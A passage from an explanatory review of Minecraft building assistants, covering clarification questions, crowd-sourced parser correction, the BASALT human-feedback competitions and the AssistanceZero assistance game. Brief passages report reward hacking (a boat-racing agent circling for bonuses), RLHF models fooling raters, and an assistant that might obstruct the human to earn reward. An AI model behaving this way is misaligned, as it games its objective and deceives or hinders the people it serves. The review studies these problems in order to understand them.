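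Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a wrong guess takes 10 actions to repair and a question takes 2. Suppose also that 13 of 100 instructions are unclear, and that a guess always fails on those and always succeeds on the rest. An assistant that never asks uses 130 actions on repairs, one that always asks uses 200 on questions, and one that asks only about the unclear instructions uses 26.

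Suppose a program asks 14 questions, eight of them about unclear instructions. Its average F1 is about 0.76, close to the best score in the competition. It uses 28 actions on questions and 50 on repairing the five mistakes it didn't prevent. The total of 78 is 52 fewer than if it never asked. But if guesses on unclear instructions succeed half the time, never asking takes only 65 actions and the program takes 53, a difference of 12. The F1 is the same in both cases because it depends on the workers' labels, not on what happens to the build.

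The ranking task also makes the assistant's job easier because the list always contains a question that a person asked about the same instruction. A player's assistant would have to compose its own question about the blocks in front of it. The organisers chose ranking partly because questions are hard to generate, and partly because composed questions are hard to score when many different ones can be correct. Ranking doesn't fully solve the scoring problem, because a question like "Which color blocks?" may fit dozens of instructions, and a program loses points if it ranks an equally good question from another instruction above the original.

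### Forty-five comparisons with live agents

The organisers also wanted to know whether people's preferences matched the automatic building scores. To find out, Mohanty and colleagues built Greenlands, a platform where a person plays the Architect and instructs an agent on a Minecraft server. During a turn, the person can fly around, look at the target and type an instruction. The agent then receives the chat and the current blocks, and acts until it stops or runs out of steps. The two alternate turns until the person declares the structure finished or gives up.

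Each worker played the same task with two unnamed agents in random order and chose the better one. The 45 comparisons (90 games) included the top two agents from 2022 and the organisers' baseline, MHB.

| Agent | Automatic F1 | Games played | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent | 0.254 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| MHB-Pegasus | 0.178 | 32 | 13 (41%) |
| MHB baseline | 0.150 | 28 | 15 (54%) |

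Mohanty and colleagues find some agreement between the automatic scores and the workers' comparisons, since Brain Agent came first in both. But the baseline, which had the lowest automatic score, beat MHB-Pegasus by nine comparisons to six, and Brain Agent beat the baseline only seven to six. These differences are too small to establish any order. If workers chose at random, a given agent would win at least nine of fifteen comparisons about 30% of the time. Workers could not mark two agents as equal on the form, although none of the agents completed the tasks or met the workers' expectations.

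The written complaints are more informative than the votes. Workers objected that agents ignored commands, used the wrong colours or built in the wrong place. One wrote that the baseline "was incapable of turning and was stuck building in one direction". Another asked Brain Agent for three blue blocks and got them, but facing the wrong way. When the worker asked for a correction, the agent began placing and destroying blocks at random.

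All three agents tended to follow the first few instructions and then stop responding or act randomly. A test that scores single turns can easily miss this problem. The agents could only move and change blocks, not ask questions, so none of the complaints is about too many questions. The organisers had hoped to combine asking and building in one agent, but neither competition measured whether a Builder that asks would save a player any work.

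### Do language models ask better questions?

A large language model can write its own question instead of choosing one from a list. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) tested several models on 100 games from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and compared them with the human Builders. It used 400 places where the human had asked for clarification or confirmation, and 40 where experts had marked a word or phrase that could refer to more than one thing.

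The human Builders almost never asked about ambiguous phrases. In 24 of the 40 cases, the ambiguity was in the conversation itself, often in remarks like "that's perfect", where the exact meaning of "that" doesn't matter. The other 16 phrases, such as "the red end" of a row, could refer to more than one thing in the game world, but the Builders didn't ask about any of these either. They usually built something and then asked "like that?" Building first is sensible when a few misplaced blocks are easy to move. The questions they did ask beforehand were mostly about missing details, such as colour or orientation, or about whether they could repeat a pattern to save the Architect some typing.

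Guessing sometimes made more work for Builders than asking would have. When one Architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the Builder misunderstood, started work, and had to make extensive changes. One of the models instead asked whether this meant a mirror image, and across which plane. If a question takes two actions, as in the illustrative sum, asking would have taken far less work than the changes did.

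| Model | Questions in the whole test | Relevant questions about the 16 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2, shown a worked example | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 383 | 5 |

Llama 3.3 asked a question at 87% of the 440 places, assuming each model answered once at each place. But it identified the ambiguity in only 5 of the 16 phrases, so it seems to have been worse at asking about the right thing than at asking at all.

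The totals don't show how often these models would ask without being told to, because the prompt stated that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear. Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models ask more often and more relevantly. But their worked example ends with a clarification question, so Llama 2 may have just copied the example. The models also differ in size and age, one person judged relevance, and nobody answered the questions to see whether the answers improved the build. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

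The worked example shows another difficulty. The Architect asks for a row of three blue blocks with a red one on "the blue block". The model places the blue blocks and asks which of them should support the red one. That is a good reply, because the first part of the instruction is clear. But the format also allows a model to ask where the red block goes and place it in the same reply.

Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025) argue in *COCORELI* that the main fault of prompted models is that they often detect missing information and then build anyway. Their system uses Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to fill in a form for each part, with fields for details such as colour and position, much like the slots in older dialogue systems. If a required field is still empty, the program blocks the action and asks the Architect for that detail. This doesn't help if the model fills the field with a confident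 mistake. For example, the model could turn "the red end" into exact coordinates for the wrong end, and the program would not detect the error.

Bhar and colleagues test the system on a construction task in which parts obey gravity and the Builder can't undo a wrong placement, so blocking every incomplete action makes sense there. In Minecraft's creative mode, where removing a block takes one click, the same rule would interrupt the game over many details that a player would rather see built and then correct.

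Neither of these studies asked players how they felt about the questions. The closest evidence is from *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026), in which six people requested changes to pictures of untidy desks and a dinner table. Their average satisfaction was 1.30 out of 5 when Google's Gemini 2.0 edited the picture without asking anything, and 3.17 when a chatbot first asked what they wanted and passed the details to Gemini. People apparently accept questions when a request is as vague as "tidy the desk up", although six participants are very few. Each person tried only three scenarios with each system, which is hardly enough for the questions to become annoying.

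## Can an assistant learn from the people who use it?

An answer to a clarification question is more useful if the assistant retains it. An assistant can learn from people in several ways, which differ in how soon the lesson takes effect and how widely it applies. The assistant can store a single fact, such as "that is a shed", for later use. Its developers can collect the mistakes that many people report, have someone correct them, and retrain the component at fault. They can also train the assistant's behaviour on recordings of people doing a task, or on people's judgments of which of two attempts is better.

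In 2019, Szlam and colleagues hoped that players would teach the assistant new concepts in conversation. They expected players to make comments such as "that house is too big" or "the window is in the middle of the wall". The assistant would improve only within the framework that engineers had designed for it.

### Storing a fact

When a player names a structure, CraftAssist stores the name as a triple in its database. In *A Data Source for Reasoning Embodied Agents*, Lanchantin, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2023) studied what kinds of question a program can answer from such a memory. They used droidlet, CraftAssist's successor, which gives every object and creature an identifier and lists facts such as "wilson has property rabbit" and "wilson has property brown". A program only has to search for matching triples to find the brown objects. It also needs coordinates and a calculation to find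 the object closest to the cow, and it needs records of earlier moments to find the object that moved farthest.

Droidlet's database code can answer all of these questions, and the group used it to generate the correct answers. They trained neural models on the same memory contents, including one based on GPT-2, an early language model. The models answered some types of question easily but had more trouble with spatial ones.

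An assistant can store a fact from a single sentence by one player and use it immediately. But the fact applies only to the object it describes, and the 2019 parser usually failed to recognize when a player was stating a fact.

### How one failed command becomes training data

Sun and colleagues tried to fix the parser's mistakes with help from crowd workers who didn't know the assistant had a parser. They connected the workers to a droidlet agent in a browser-based voxel world. The workers saw a list of the agent's abilities and typed whatever commands they liked for at least five minutes.

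One of the commands in the paper is "dig a moat around the fort". Suppose that the parser misses the location, so the agent digs a hole beside itself. The correction would then go as follows:

1. The interface asks the worker whether the agent carried out the command, and accepts no new command until the worker answers. The worker says no.
2. The interface shows how the agent interpreted the command. The worker says that this interpretation is wrong, so the interface records the command and its parse as a language error.
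3. Other workers, who have passed a test for this job, answer one to three questions each about parts of the command. They identify the action as digging, the location as "around" something, and "fort" as the name of that thing.
4. A program assembles their answers into a correct action dictionary and adds it to the training data.
5. The program retrains the parser and installs the new version before the next group of workers arrives.

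Now suppose the parser interprets the command correctly, but the agent digs around a house instead of the fort. The worker confirms that the agent understood the words but reports that it chose the wrong object. The interface saves the command with a snapshot of the world, and another worker marks the blocks that make up the fort. This example becomes training data for the vision model, a network that takes a description and the grid of blocks and estimates the probability that each block belongs to the described object. The model uses the shape and colour of the blocks, so it can in principle find a fort that nobody has named.

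The workers' answers therefore determine which component receives the correction. A modular design helps here because a worker who doesn't know how the components work can still judge whether the agent misunderstood the words or picked the wrong object.

Some failures lead to no correction. The grammar has no way to represent "Let's play chess." "Build a camel" fits the grammar, but the agent may not have learned what a camel is, and the procedure gives workers no way to show it one.

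### Twenty-two rounds of correction

The group ran 22 rounds. Workers used the original parser for the first five, which took three weeks. After that, the group installed a retrained parser every round. The group began to collect and correct vision errors in the eleventh round.

| What the workers produced | Number |
|---|---|
| All commands | 22,685 |
| Different commands within the agent's abilities | 18,163 |
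| Reported failures of any kind | 7,461 |
| Reported language errors | 2,559 |
| Reported language errors that other workers then labelled | 2,403 |
| Labelled reports in which the parser really was wrong | 2,138 |

When workers blamed the parser, they were right 89% of the time, but they caught only about 43% of its known errors. One possible reason is that a wrong parse can still produce the right action. If the parser drops the word "red" from "destroy the red cube" and there is only one cube, the worker sees nothing wrong.

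In early runs, the group added only misinterpreted commands to the parser's training data. This caused what the paper calls feedback effects, so the group switched to labelling every distinct command, including those the parser had interpreted correctly. The change made the training data more representative, but it also made workers' reports of language errors much less important, because the group labelled commands whether or not workers had reported them. Reports still determined which examples reached the vision model. Workers marked 695 vision errors, and 469 of them became new training examples, in addition to 1,538 that a script had generated from simple shapes such as cubes, domes and arches.

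To measure the improvement, Sun and colleagues set aside part of each round's data for testing and compared three versions of each component:

- The baseline learned only from the data available before the first round.
- The updated version also learned from everything collected up to a given round.
- The "re-biased" version was the updated one with a final period of training on the original data alone.

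The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points. On the test data from all rounds, the updated versions improved steadily as more data arrived and did better than the baseline. On the original test data they did worse than the baseline, even though they had more training examples. Most of the original commands came from people imagining what they might ask for, whereas people in the new rounds were watching an agent respond. The final training on the original data recovered most of this loss but reduced the gain on the new data. The paper presents the gains as curves and gives no final accuracy, so it supports the claim that the updated versions improved but not a claim about how much.

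The baseline received no new data, so the comparison shows that examples from real use help, but not whether installing a new version after every round helps. To test that, the group would have needed another parser, trained on the same number of commands collected in a single batch from people using the original agent. The results also cover only each component's accuracy, not how often the whole agent did what a worker asked.

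The paper is more precise about costs. After redesigning the workers' interface four times, the group collected 3.5 times as many language errors per dollar as it had with the original. The biggest improvement came from the second redesign, which made workers answer the questions after every command and told them what the agent was doing. The last redesign added bonuses for workers who typed many commands, varied them, and wrote some that differed from all earlier ones.

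These bonuses are a good way to find a parser's weaknesses, but they reward unusual requests, whereas Szlam and colleagues expected ordinary players to repeat the same common ones. The baseline parser's accuracy fell on data from later rounds, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks became harder. The bonuses may be partly responsible, and removing duplicate commands makes common requests even rarer in the data.

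### Tasks that no program can score

A command to dig a moat has a correct parse that several people can agree on. There is nothing comparable for a request to build a house that suits the village. The BASALT competitions, whose name stands for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks", addressed this problem in 2021 and 2022. According to the proposal for the first one, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. The tasks in 2022 were the same as in 2021:

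- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- Build "a beautiful waterfall" in the mountains within five minutes, then move to a good viewpoint and end the game, which counts as taking a picture.
- Fence in at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house within five minutes, without harming the village.
- Build a house in the style of the village within twelve minutes, in a suitable place and again without harming the village, then turn slowly to show its walls and roof.

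A program could check whether water is flowing, but an agent could pass that check by emptying its bucket onto flat ground. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent trained to play a boat-racing game that earned more points by circling forever and collecting bonus items, without ever finishing the race. The organisers therefore replaced the reward with a short description in English, recordings of people doing the tasks, and human judges.

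### From pairs of videos to a ranking

A judge watches videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, then decides which did better or calls it a draw. Choosing the better of two half-finished animal pens is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. In 2021, the judges were hired contractors. In 2022, they were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and explain each choice in writing. After removing 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons from 65 people.

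A rating system called TrueSkill turns the comparisons into scores. For each agent, it keeps an estimate of skill, $\mu$, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, $\sigma$. If draws are left out, it predicts the chance that agent A beats agent B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ represents how much an agent's performance varies between attempts, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. After each comparison, the system raises the winner's $\mu$ and lowers the loser's. The change is larger if the outcome was surprising or the agent's rating was still uncertain. A strong agent gains almost nothing by beating one that acts at random, but loses a lot if a judge prefers the random one.

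The organisers calculated separate ratings for each task, because an agent may be good at finding caves and bad at building houses. Before averaging them, they rescaled each rating $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

where $m$ is the mean of all the agents' ratings on that task and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. The lower limit of 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the competition. Suppose that all the agents build equally bad houses, so $s$ is only 0.1, and one of them has a rating 0.2 above the mean. Without the limit it would score 2, as if it were far better than the rest, but with the limit it scores 0.2. This precaution mattered in 2021, when every team's final score for the house was between −0.06 and 0.18.

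An agent's score depends on which other agents took part, and these differed between 2021 and 2022. The rise in the winner's average from 0.67 to 0.73 therefore doesn't show that the 2022 winner was better. Shah and colleagues also warn that the top three in 2021 were so close that another set of judgments might have put them in a different order.

### What the winning entries learned

The organisers wanted teams to use human feedback but allowed any method, and both winners relied heavily on scripts. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, trained one network to walk by imitating the recordings and another to recognise things such as caves, water and animals from about 82,000 labelled images. It left most of the rest to hand-written rules, such as one that ended the cave task as soon as the second network indicated with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

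None of the top teams that year asked people for feedback during training. NotYourRL, which came third, planned to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer, and then use it for reinforcement learning. The team ran short of time, so it generated the preferences by rule, always ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The network chose the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of its entry. The network had probably learned to tell human players from programs, but little about what makes a good waterfall.

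In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a network that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. The agents could now move around competently, so the differences between them were mostly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the following scores for some of the entries, two expert players and two simple agents:

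| Player or agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
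| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp divided each task into searching for something and then acting on it. For the animal pen, VPT moved the agent, one network found the animals, another looked for flat ground, and a hand-written program chose which to use at each moment. To build a house, the agent ran scripts for pillars, walls and doors, and used the screen image to identify which stage it had reached. GoUp scored well above the other teams on the house because programmers had scripted most of the construction.

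UniTeam's agent copied people more directly. It used VPT to find the moment in the recordings that most resembled its own situation, then repeated what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). The voggite team improved the imitation baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions and by adding rules, such as climbing down to take the picture after pouring the water.

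KAIROS entered again in 2022 with a method much closer to what the organisers had in mind. People compared videos of its agent during training, and a network learned rewards that would explain their choices. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the total rewards $R$ that the network assigns to each:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

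If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions match people's choices. The agent then learns to get more reward while also imitating the recordings.

KAIROS scored −0.36, about the same as the imitation baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to learn from comparisons, scored −0.38. Both won prizes for their research, but neither result suggests that comparisons improved an agent's behaviour. This may be partly because the rules allowed at most four days of training on a single graphics card and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks.

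Both expert players outscored every agent on every task. The gap between the best agent and the lower-scoring expert ranged from 0.73 on the waterfall task to 2.18 on the animal pen task. The agents date from 2022, so these gaps don't measure how well systems from late 2026 could do on the same tasks.

### What the BEDD dataset adds

The scores rank the agents but don't show what they did wrong. The organisers' published dataset, BEDD, gives some of this detail. It includes 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks. On average, people took about one minute to find a cave and six and a half to build a house. The dataset counts 95% of the attempts as successful, which means that the player chose to end the game before dying or running out of time, regardless of how well they did the task.

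The other part contains the 3,049 comparisons from 2022, which cover 17 participants, including the experts, the imitation baseline and the random agent. Besides choosing the better video and giving a reason, each judge answered questions about particular achievements and qualities, such as which player seemed more human. Counting these answers, the judges made 27,905 separate comparisons. Researchers can have people compare a new agent with the recorded videos without repeating the earlier judgments.

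From these answers, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp came closer than the other agents to the experts' rate of creating waterfalls, but it chose poor locations and took poor pictures. A program that only checked for a waterfall would have missed both faults. In the cave task, GoUp often reached places where caves were likely but failed to find one, so its cave detector may have been the weak point.

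BASALT agents are not assistants in this report's sense, because each team trained a separate agent for each task and no player was in the world with it. A judge who disliked a roof could prefer the other video but couldn't ask the agent to change the roof. Still, people who use an assistant often care about qualities such as beauty that no program can score, and paired comparisons are a practical way to find out which version of an assistant satisfies them better.

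### Can one player teach it something new?

The first five rounds of Sun and colleagues' experiment took about four days each. At that rate, a player who reported a misunderstood command on Monday would wait until Friday for a better parser, which might still get that command wrong. The correction also changes the parser for everyone. This is useful for common English, but if one player uses "castle" for any tall building and another uses it for one particular ruin, a shared parser can't learn both meanings from commands alone.

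An assistant can learn faster from one person if the task is small enough. The computer in SHRDLURN learned from each player within a single session, but only by matching the player's words to actions its programmers had already defined.

More recent agents use a language model and a written memory. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and acts through Mineflayer. The agent stores named places, objects, preferences and earlier commitments, and records whether it saw each one, inferred it or was told it by the player. In the paper's illustration of how the agent should work, a player stands at a store of tools and types "remember this as weapon_storage". Later, at the entrance to a mine, the player asks for a pickaxe. The agent plans to go to the store, asks whether the player wants iron or diamond, and saves the answer as a preference for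 similar requests.

A second example shows how hard it is to tell what a player's statement applies to. The player asks for twenty oak logs, and the agent asks whether there are oak trees nearby. "Within 10 blocks", the player replies. The agent reduces its search distance from 100 blocks to 10 and stores this as a preference for future oak searches. But the player was describing one place, so if the agent reused the preference in a desert, it would give up too soon. The system can mark a preference as out of date and check it with the player again, but this helps only if the agent notices that circumstances have changed.

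Eight experienced players tried the system. They gave it 44 tasks of their own, which it divided into 216 smaller steps, and it failed at 71 of those steps, or 33%. The most common failure was faulty code, with 24 cases. In six cases the agent couldn't tell what the player was referring to, for example with "the block I'm looking at". Five of the eight players eventually got a failed task to work by simplifying it, explaining it more precisely or guiding the agent by hand.

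Six of the eight players found the agent's memory helpful. The study didn't test a version without the memory, so it can't show whether the memory raised the success rate. Several players wanted corrections to last longer, and one said, "If I correct it once, it should remember next time." Mohan Doss and colleagues list this among the system's limitations. The agent stores names and preferences, but it has limited ability to generalise a correction and apply it in a later session. Several players also asked to see what the agent had stored, which would let them correct a bad entry, such as the ten-block search distance, before it caused trouble.

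*How²* (2025) studies an agent that asks a teacher how to do something, rather than which object the player means, and keeps the answer for later tasks. The teacher is a program prompted to act as an expert Minecraft mentor. For example, when the agent has to craft an acacia pressure plate and finds nothing relevant in its memory, it asks the teacher for instructions. A separate check is supposed to determine whether a stored answer suits the current situation.

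The check is necessary because a stored procedure that works for one task can be wrong for another. In one failure, the agent retrieved a plan for an oak boat that didn't directly apply to its current task. A person would probably see which parts of the plan to keep or change. In another case, the agent never consulted its memory, so it didn't ask the teacher either. The teacher is a program playing the role of an expert, so the experiments don't show how well the agent would learn from an ordinary player, who may answer vaguely or not at all.

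Both systems store what they are told, which the fixed components of 2019 could do only for names and similar facts. Neither study reports a lesson like the one Szlam and colleagues imagined, in which a player teaches the phrase "every other" by example. That phrase would now be a poor test because it appears so often in the text used to train language models. A better test would use a word that a player made up, like "r-window", which an Architect invented in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The player would explain the word once, then a few days later ask for an r-window of a different size on a different building. If a copy of the assistant that was never given the explanation did just as well, the lesson would have made no difference.

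## Can an assistant help when nobody tells it the goal?

Almost every assistant described so far waits for the player to type something. A friend who helps a player finish a half-built house often needs no instructions. If the player has outlined a floor and started on one wall, the friend can begin the opposite wall, and stop if the player starts taking it down. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help like this. The assistant has no chat and never sees a plan of the house, so it has to infer the goal from what the player builds and breaks.

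### One reward, known to only one player

An assistance game is a formal model of this situation. A human and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward, but only the human knows at first what the reward depends on. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to papers of 2014 and 2016, which called it a hidden-goal decision problem and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. An assistance game consists of:

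- a set $S$ of states of the world, with one set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and one for the assistant, $A^R$
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a probability distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ from which the game draws a starting state and a goal
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the goal $\theta$
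- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human chooses actions with a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The assistant chooses with a policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history of states and actions so far. On average, the pair earns

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

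The goal $\theta$ appears in the human's policy but not in the assistant's, so the assistant can learn about the goal only from what the human does. For a given human policy, the best assistant maximizes $J$.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual last stage of chatbot training, in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. They argue that RLHF can reward a model for fooling its raters. RLHF also scores one reply at a time, which gives the model little reason to stay uncertain or to ask what the user wants. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the house itself, so the assistant gains nothing by convincing the player that a bad house is good.

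### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

To test the idea, the group built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, or MBAG. Its world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. At every step, the human and the assistant can each do nothing, move one cell, or place or break a block within reach. Both have unlimited blocks. The goal is to build a house from the CraftAssist recordings, shrunk if necessary to fit into 9 × 8 × 8 cells, and only the human can see the target house. The group set some houses aside for testing and did not train the assistant on them.

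Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the group estimates that MBAG has more than $10^{400}$, too many for any assistant to consider one by one. But most arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house, and once a player has built two walls, those walls rule out most houses too.

Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current blocks into the goal. The reward for a step is the reduction in this distance:

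$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after both players have acted. A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The published formula reverses the two terms, which would reward mistakes.)

The reward is the same whichever player places the block, and the formula doesn't subtract anything for the human's effort. The discount factor gives the assistant a reason to work. The group set $\gamma$ to 0.95 in training, so a correct block placed ten steps from now is worth 0.60 of one placed immediately. Two players who build at the same time therefore get more reward than one who builds alone.

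### What one broken block reveals

Suppose a player is building a wall eight blocks long, and the assistant thinks the goal is equally likely to be three or five rows high. The wall currently has four rows. Removing a block from the fourth row would be correct if the goal is three rows and wrong if it is five, so its average reward would be zero.

Now the player breaks one block in the fourth row. If the wall should be three high, a player might do this with probability 0.30. If it should be five high, the block was correct, and the player would break it only by accident or to get past, with probability 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in a height of three becomes

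$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.15}{0.16} \approx 0.94$$

Removing another block from that row now earns 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 on average, so the assistant should break the remaining seven. Waiting until the player breaks a second block would raise the belief above 0.99, but the player would have done work that the assistant could have done. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same dilemma in a simpler grid world, where a helper watches a person put together two coloured blocks. It points out that late help is of little use, and that help towards the wrong goal can waste more effort than it saves.

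The trained assistant behaved in much the same way when it played with real people. In a video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant has built stone walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. In other videos it digs out a foundation after the player has marked the outline, and continues a roof while the player works elsewhere, though nobody programmed these behaviours separately.

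### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

The group first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't separately work out what the goal is. Its partner in these games was a human model, a program that stands in for the player. The results are averages over 1,000 games with test houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
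|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO built houses easily when it could see the goal. Without the goal, it learned to do nothing before it learned which blocks would be right. A placement that is correct with probability $p$ earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. An untrained assistant chooses cells almost at random, so it loses a point on nearly every block it places and would score higher by doing nothing.

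The shared reward makes this worse because the assistant receives credit for the human's correct blocks as well as its own, so it is hard to tell which of its actions helped. Even a sensible guess sometimes earns a reward of −1.

The best version of PPO received reward only for the blocks it placed itself, plus an extra training signal for choosing the right block type. It helped a little, but the reward changed the assistant's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might learn to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. They tried 21 combinations of changes, one of which produced an assistant that did more harm than good, with a contribution of −14.4%. Training PPO's network to also predict the goal didn't improve the best version.

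### Separating the goal from the choice of action

AssistanceZero is an extension of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero plans by tree search, which means that it tries out sequences of moves in simulation before making one. For this it has to know what each move leads to and who has won at the end. An assistant in MBAG doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. A single neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

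- a policy, which gives a first estimate of how good each of the assistant's actions is
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search then repeats the following steps, 100 times per move in training and 20 times in the tests:

1. It picks an action $a$ for the assistant at the current point $h$ in the imagined game.
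2. It draws an action for the human from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting blocks and estimates the reward from the goal prediction. For example, if a cell should contain stone with probability 0.8 and air with probability 0.2, placing stone there is worth 0.6.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't explored, takes the network's value for that situation, and updates the averages for all the actions on the way.

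In the first step, it picks the action with the highest

$$Q(h, a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $\pi$ is the policy's estimate, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. After the search, the assistant favours the action tried most often.

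The estimate in the third step uses a different goal prediction for each player. The search scores the human's imagined action with the prediction made after that action, because the action is evidence about the goal. It scores the assistant's action with the prediction made before it, because the assistant can't see the goal and so its action gives no evidence about it.

In training, the assistant plays with the human model. Each game supplies the actual house as the correct answer for the goal prediction, and the human model's moves as the correct answers for the action prediction. The assistant can learn what houses look like even from games in which it placed no blocks, which PPO couldn't do from rewards alone. The search results train the policy, and the rewards that followed train the value.

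Memory was essential. A version of AssistanceZero without it built −0.6% of the house, compared with 25.2% for the full version in the same test. Search was essential only in training. The trained assistant did just as well when it followed its policy directly, which makes it easier to run. The documentation for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, suggests turning search off on a computer without a graphics card.

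### Who should the assistant practise with?

The assistant trains with a human model because it needs far more practice than people could give it. This model also determines what the assistant learns from each of the player's actions. In the wall example, if players often broke correct blocks, so that the second probability were 0.15 instead of 0.02, the belief in a height of three would rise only to 0.67.

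To find a realistic model of a human player, the group recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the goal or talking. The group then compared eight models. Two were trained with reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible, three imitated the recordings, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search.

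| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took while building alone. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and 12.23 to about one in 200,000.

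The models trained by reinforcement learning built too fast and in ways that people don't. The imitators predicted single actions best but built too slowly. A small mistake took them into a situation unlike any in the recordings, where they were more likely to make another. piKL searches for actions that bring the house closer to the goal, starting from those the imitator predicts are likely. This lets it recover from mistakes while still building much as a person would. When the group put more weight on the goal, the model completed 60% of the house in five minutes, and when they put more weight on imitation, it completed 36%. The setting they chose gave 44%, close to people's 42%.

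The group also trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reinforcement learning models did worst. For the remaining experiments, the group used the piKL model based on all 18 sessions.

### Results with simulated and real players

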